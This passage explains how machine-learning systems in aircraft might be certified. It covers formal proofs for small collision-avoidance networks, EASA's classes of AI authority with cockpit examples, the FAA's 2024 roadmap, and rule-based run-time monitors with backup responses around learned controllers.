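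For small networks, proof can sometimes replace sampling. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues analysed 45 networks for an experimental collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They proved that certain networks would never report "clear of conflict" with an aircraft directly ahead and approaching, and they found an input that violated another property. Each network had only 300 artificial neurons, and the method becomes very slow as networks grow. Someone must also state the property before it can be proved, and nobody can do that for a concept like "drowsy".

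### What the regulators propose

EASA sorts applications of artificial intelligence by how they share work and authority with people. The cockpit examples below are illustrations.

| EASA class | Division of work | Possible cockpit example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps the person perceive or understand | Highlights the runway in a camera image |
| 1B | Helps the person decide | Ranks diversion airports |
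| 2A, cooperation | Carries out tasks under the person's direction | Prepares and flies the diversion the captain chose |
| 2B, collaboration | Works with the person towards a shared goal and can adapt the plan | Proposes a new airport when the weather changes, and shares out the tasks |
| 3, advanced automation | Decides and acts with little or no human involvement | Lands the aircraft after the pilot collapses |

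The demands on the developer grow with the machine's authority and with the harm an error could cause. The classes have the same weakness as other levels of automation, so an assessor must still ask what the person can see and how much time they have.

In November 2025 EASA published its first proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, and the consultation ran until February 2026. The proposal covers classes 1 and 2. EASA planned a second proposal to apply the specifications to particular fields of aviation. Until the process is complete, a company that wants approval has to agree on its own conditions with the agency.

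The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety sets out an approach without creating new rules. It separates "learned" systems, which stop changing before approval, from "learning" systems, which continue to change in service. Learned systems are much easier to approve because the tested version is the one that flies. The FAA wants to start with low-risk uses and move to higher-risk ones as it gains experience. It also warns against treating AI like a person, so that responsibility stays with the people who design and use it.

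### A rule-based monitor around a learned controller

If nobody can prove that a learned controller is safe enough by itself, a designer can add a run-time monitor with a backup response. The strictest evidence then has to cover the monitor and the backup response, which can both follow written rules that engineers can test by the usual methods.

Suppose a learned controller makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours. To meet a target of one uncontained error in a billion hours, the monitor and its backup must contain all but one in a million of these errors. Engineers might be able to justify that figure for a monitor that does a short calculation of height and speed, but only if the monitor does not fail for the same reason as the controller. If both use the same camera, dirt on the lens could make them fail together.

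In 2020 Darren Cofer and colleagues demonstrated the approach with a neural network that used a camera to steer a taxiing aircraft. Several monitors checked the network's behaviour in different ways, and the system stayed safe even when the network had defects. Taxiing is a favourable case because the aircraft can always stop. In flight, the designer must provide another safe response for each phase, such as levelling off or climbing away, and check that the aircraft has enough height, thrust and fuel for it.

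The monitor can enforce only limits that somebody has written down. A monitor that keeps an aircraft clear of terrain will not stop the learned controller from flying it to a closed airport. The applicant must either write a rule for that case or rely on the crew to catch the error. If it relies on the crew, it should test real crews by introducing the error without warning before anyone counts their response as a safeguard.
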